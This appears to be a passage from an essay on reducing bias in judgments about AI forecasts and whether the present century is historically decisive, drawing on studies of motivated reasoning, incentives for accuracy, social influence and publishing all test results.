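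Telling people to be fair seems to do little to reduce bias. Carter and McKenna discuss an experiment by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge on political arguments, in which participants favoured their own side although the researchers had asked them to be objective. More specific advice works better. In a 1984 study, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked people to consider whether they would have judged a piece of research the same way if it had reached the opposite result. This reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair as possible. Asking this question is close to steelmanning and takes only a minute, so anyone reading a new forecast about AI could try it.

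Carter and McKenna also cite evidence that paying people for accurate answers reduces political bias, and that experts don't show this bias when judging questions in their own field. Both findings are hard to apply here. Researchers can pay for accuracy only when they know the right answer, and nobody will know for a long time whether this century was decisive. Payment may also have led some people to admit what they already believed. And being an expert in training AI systems doesn't make someone an expert in judging which periods of history matter most, which nobody gets much practice at.

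For a community, social influence is the better-studied problem. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked people to estimate facts such as crime figures and let some of them see one another's answers. The estimates of those who saw other answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. This supports asking forecasters for their own view before they hear anyone else's, but it doesn't show that people who have spent years in a community can work out what they would have thought on their own.

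None of these studies involved people who think they live at the climax of history, and nobody seems to have tested a line of retreat or a norm of politeness on them. The safest remedies may be those that work even if everyone stays biased. In the example of the ten tests, the listener's problem was seeing only one result. If the researchers announced all ten tests in advance and published every result, the listener could judge the evidence properly without knowing what the researchers had hoped to find.
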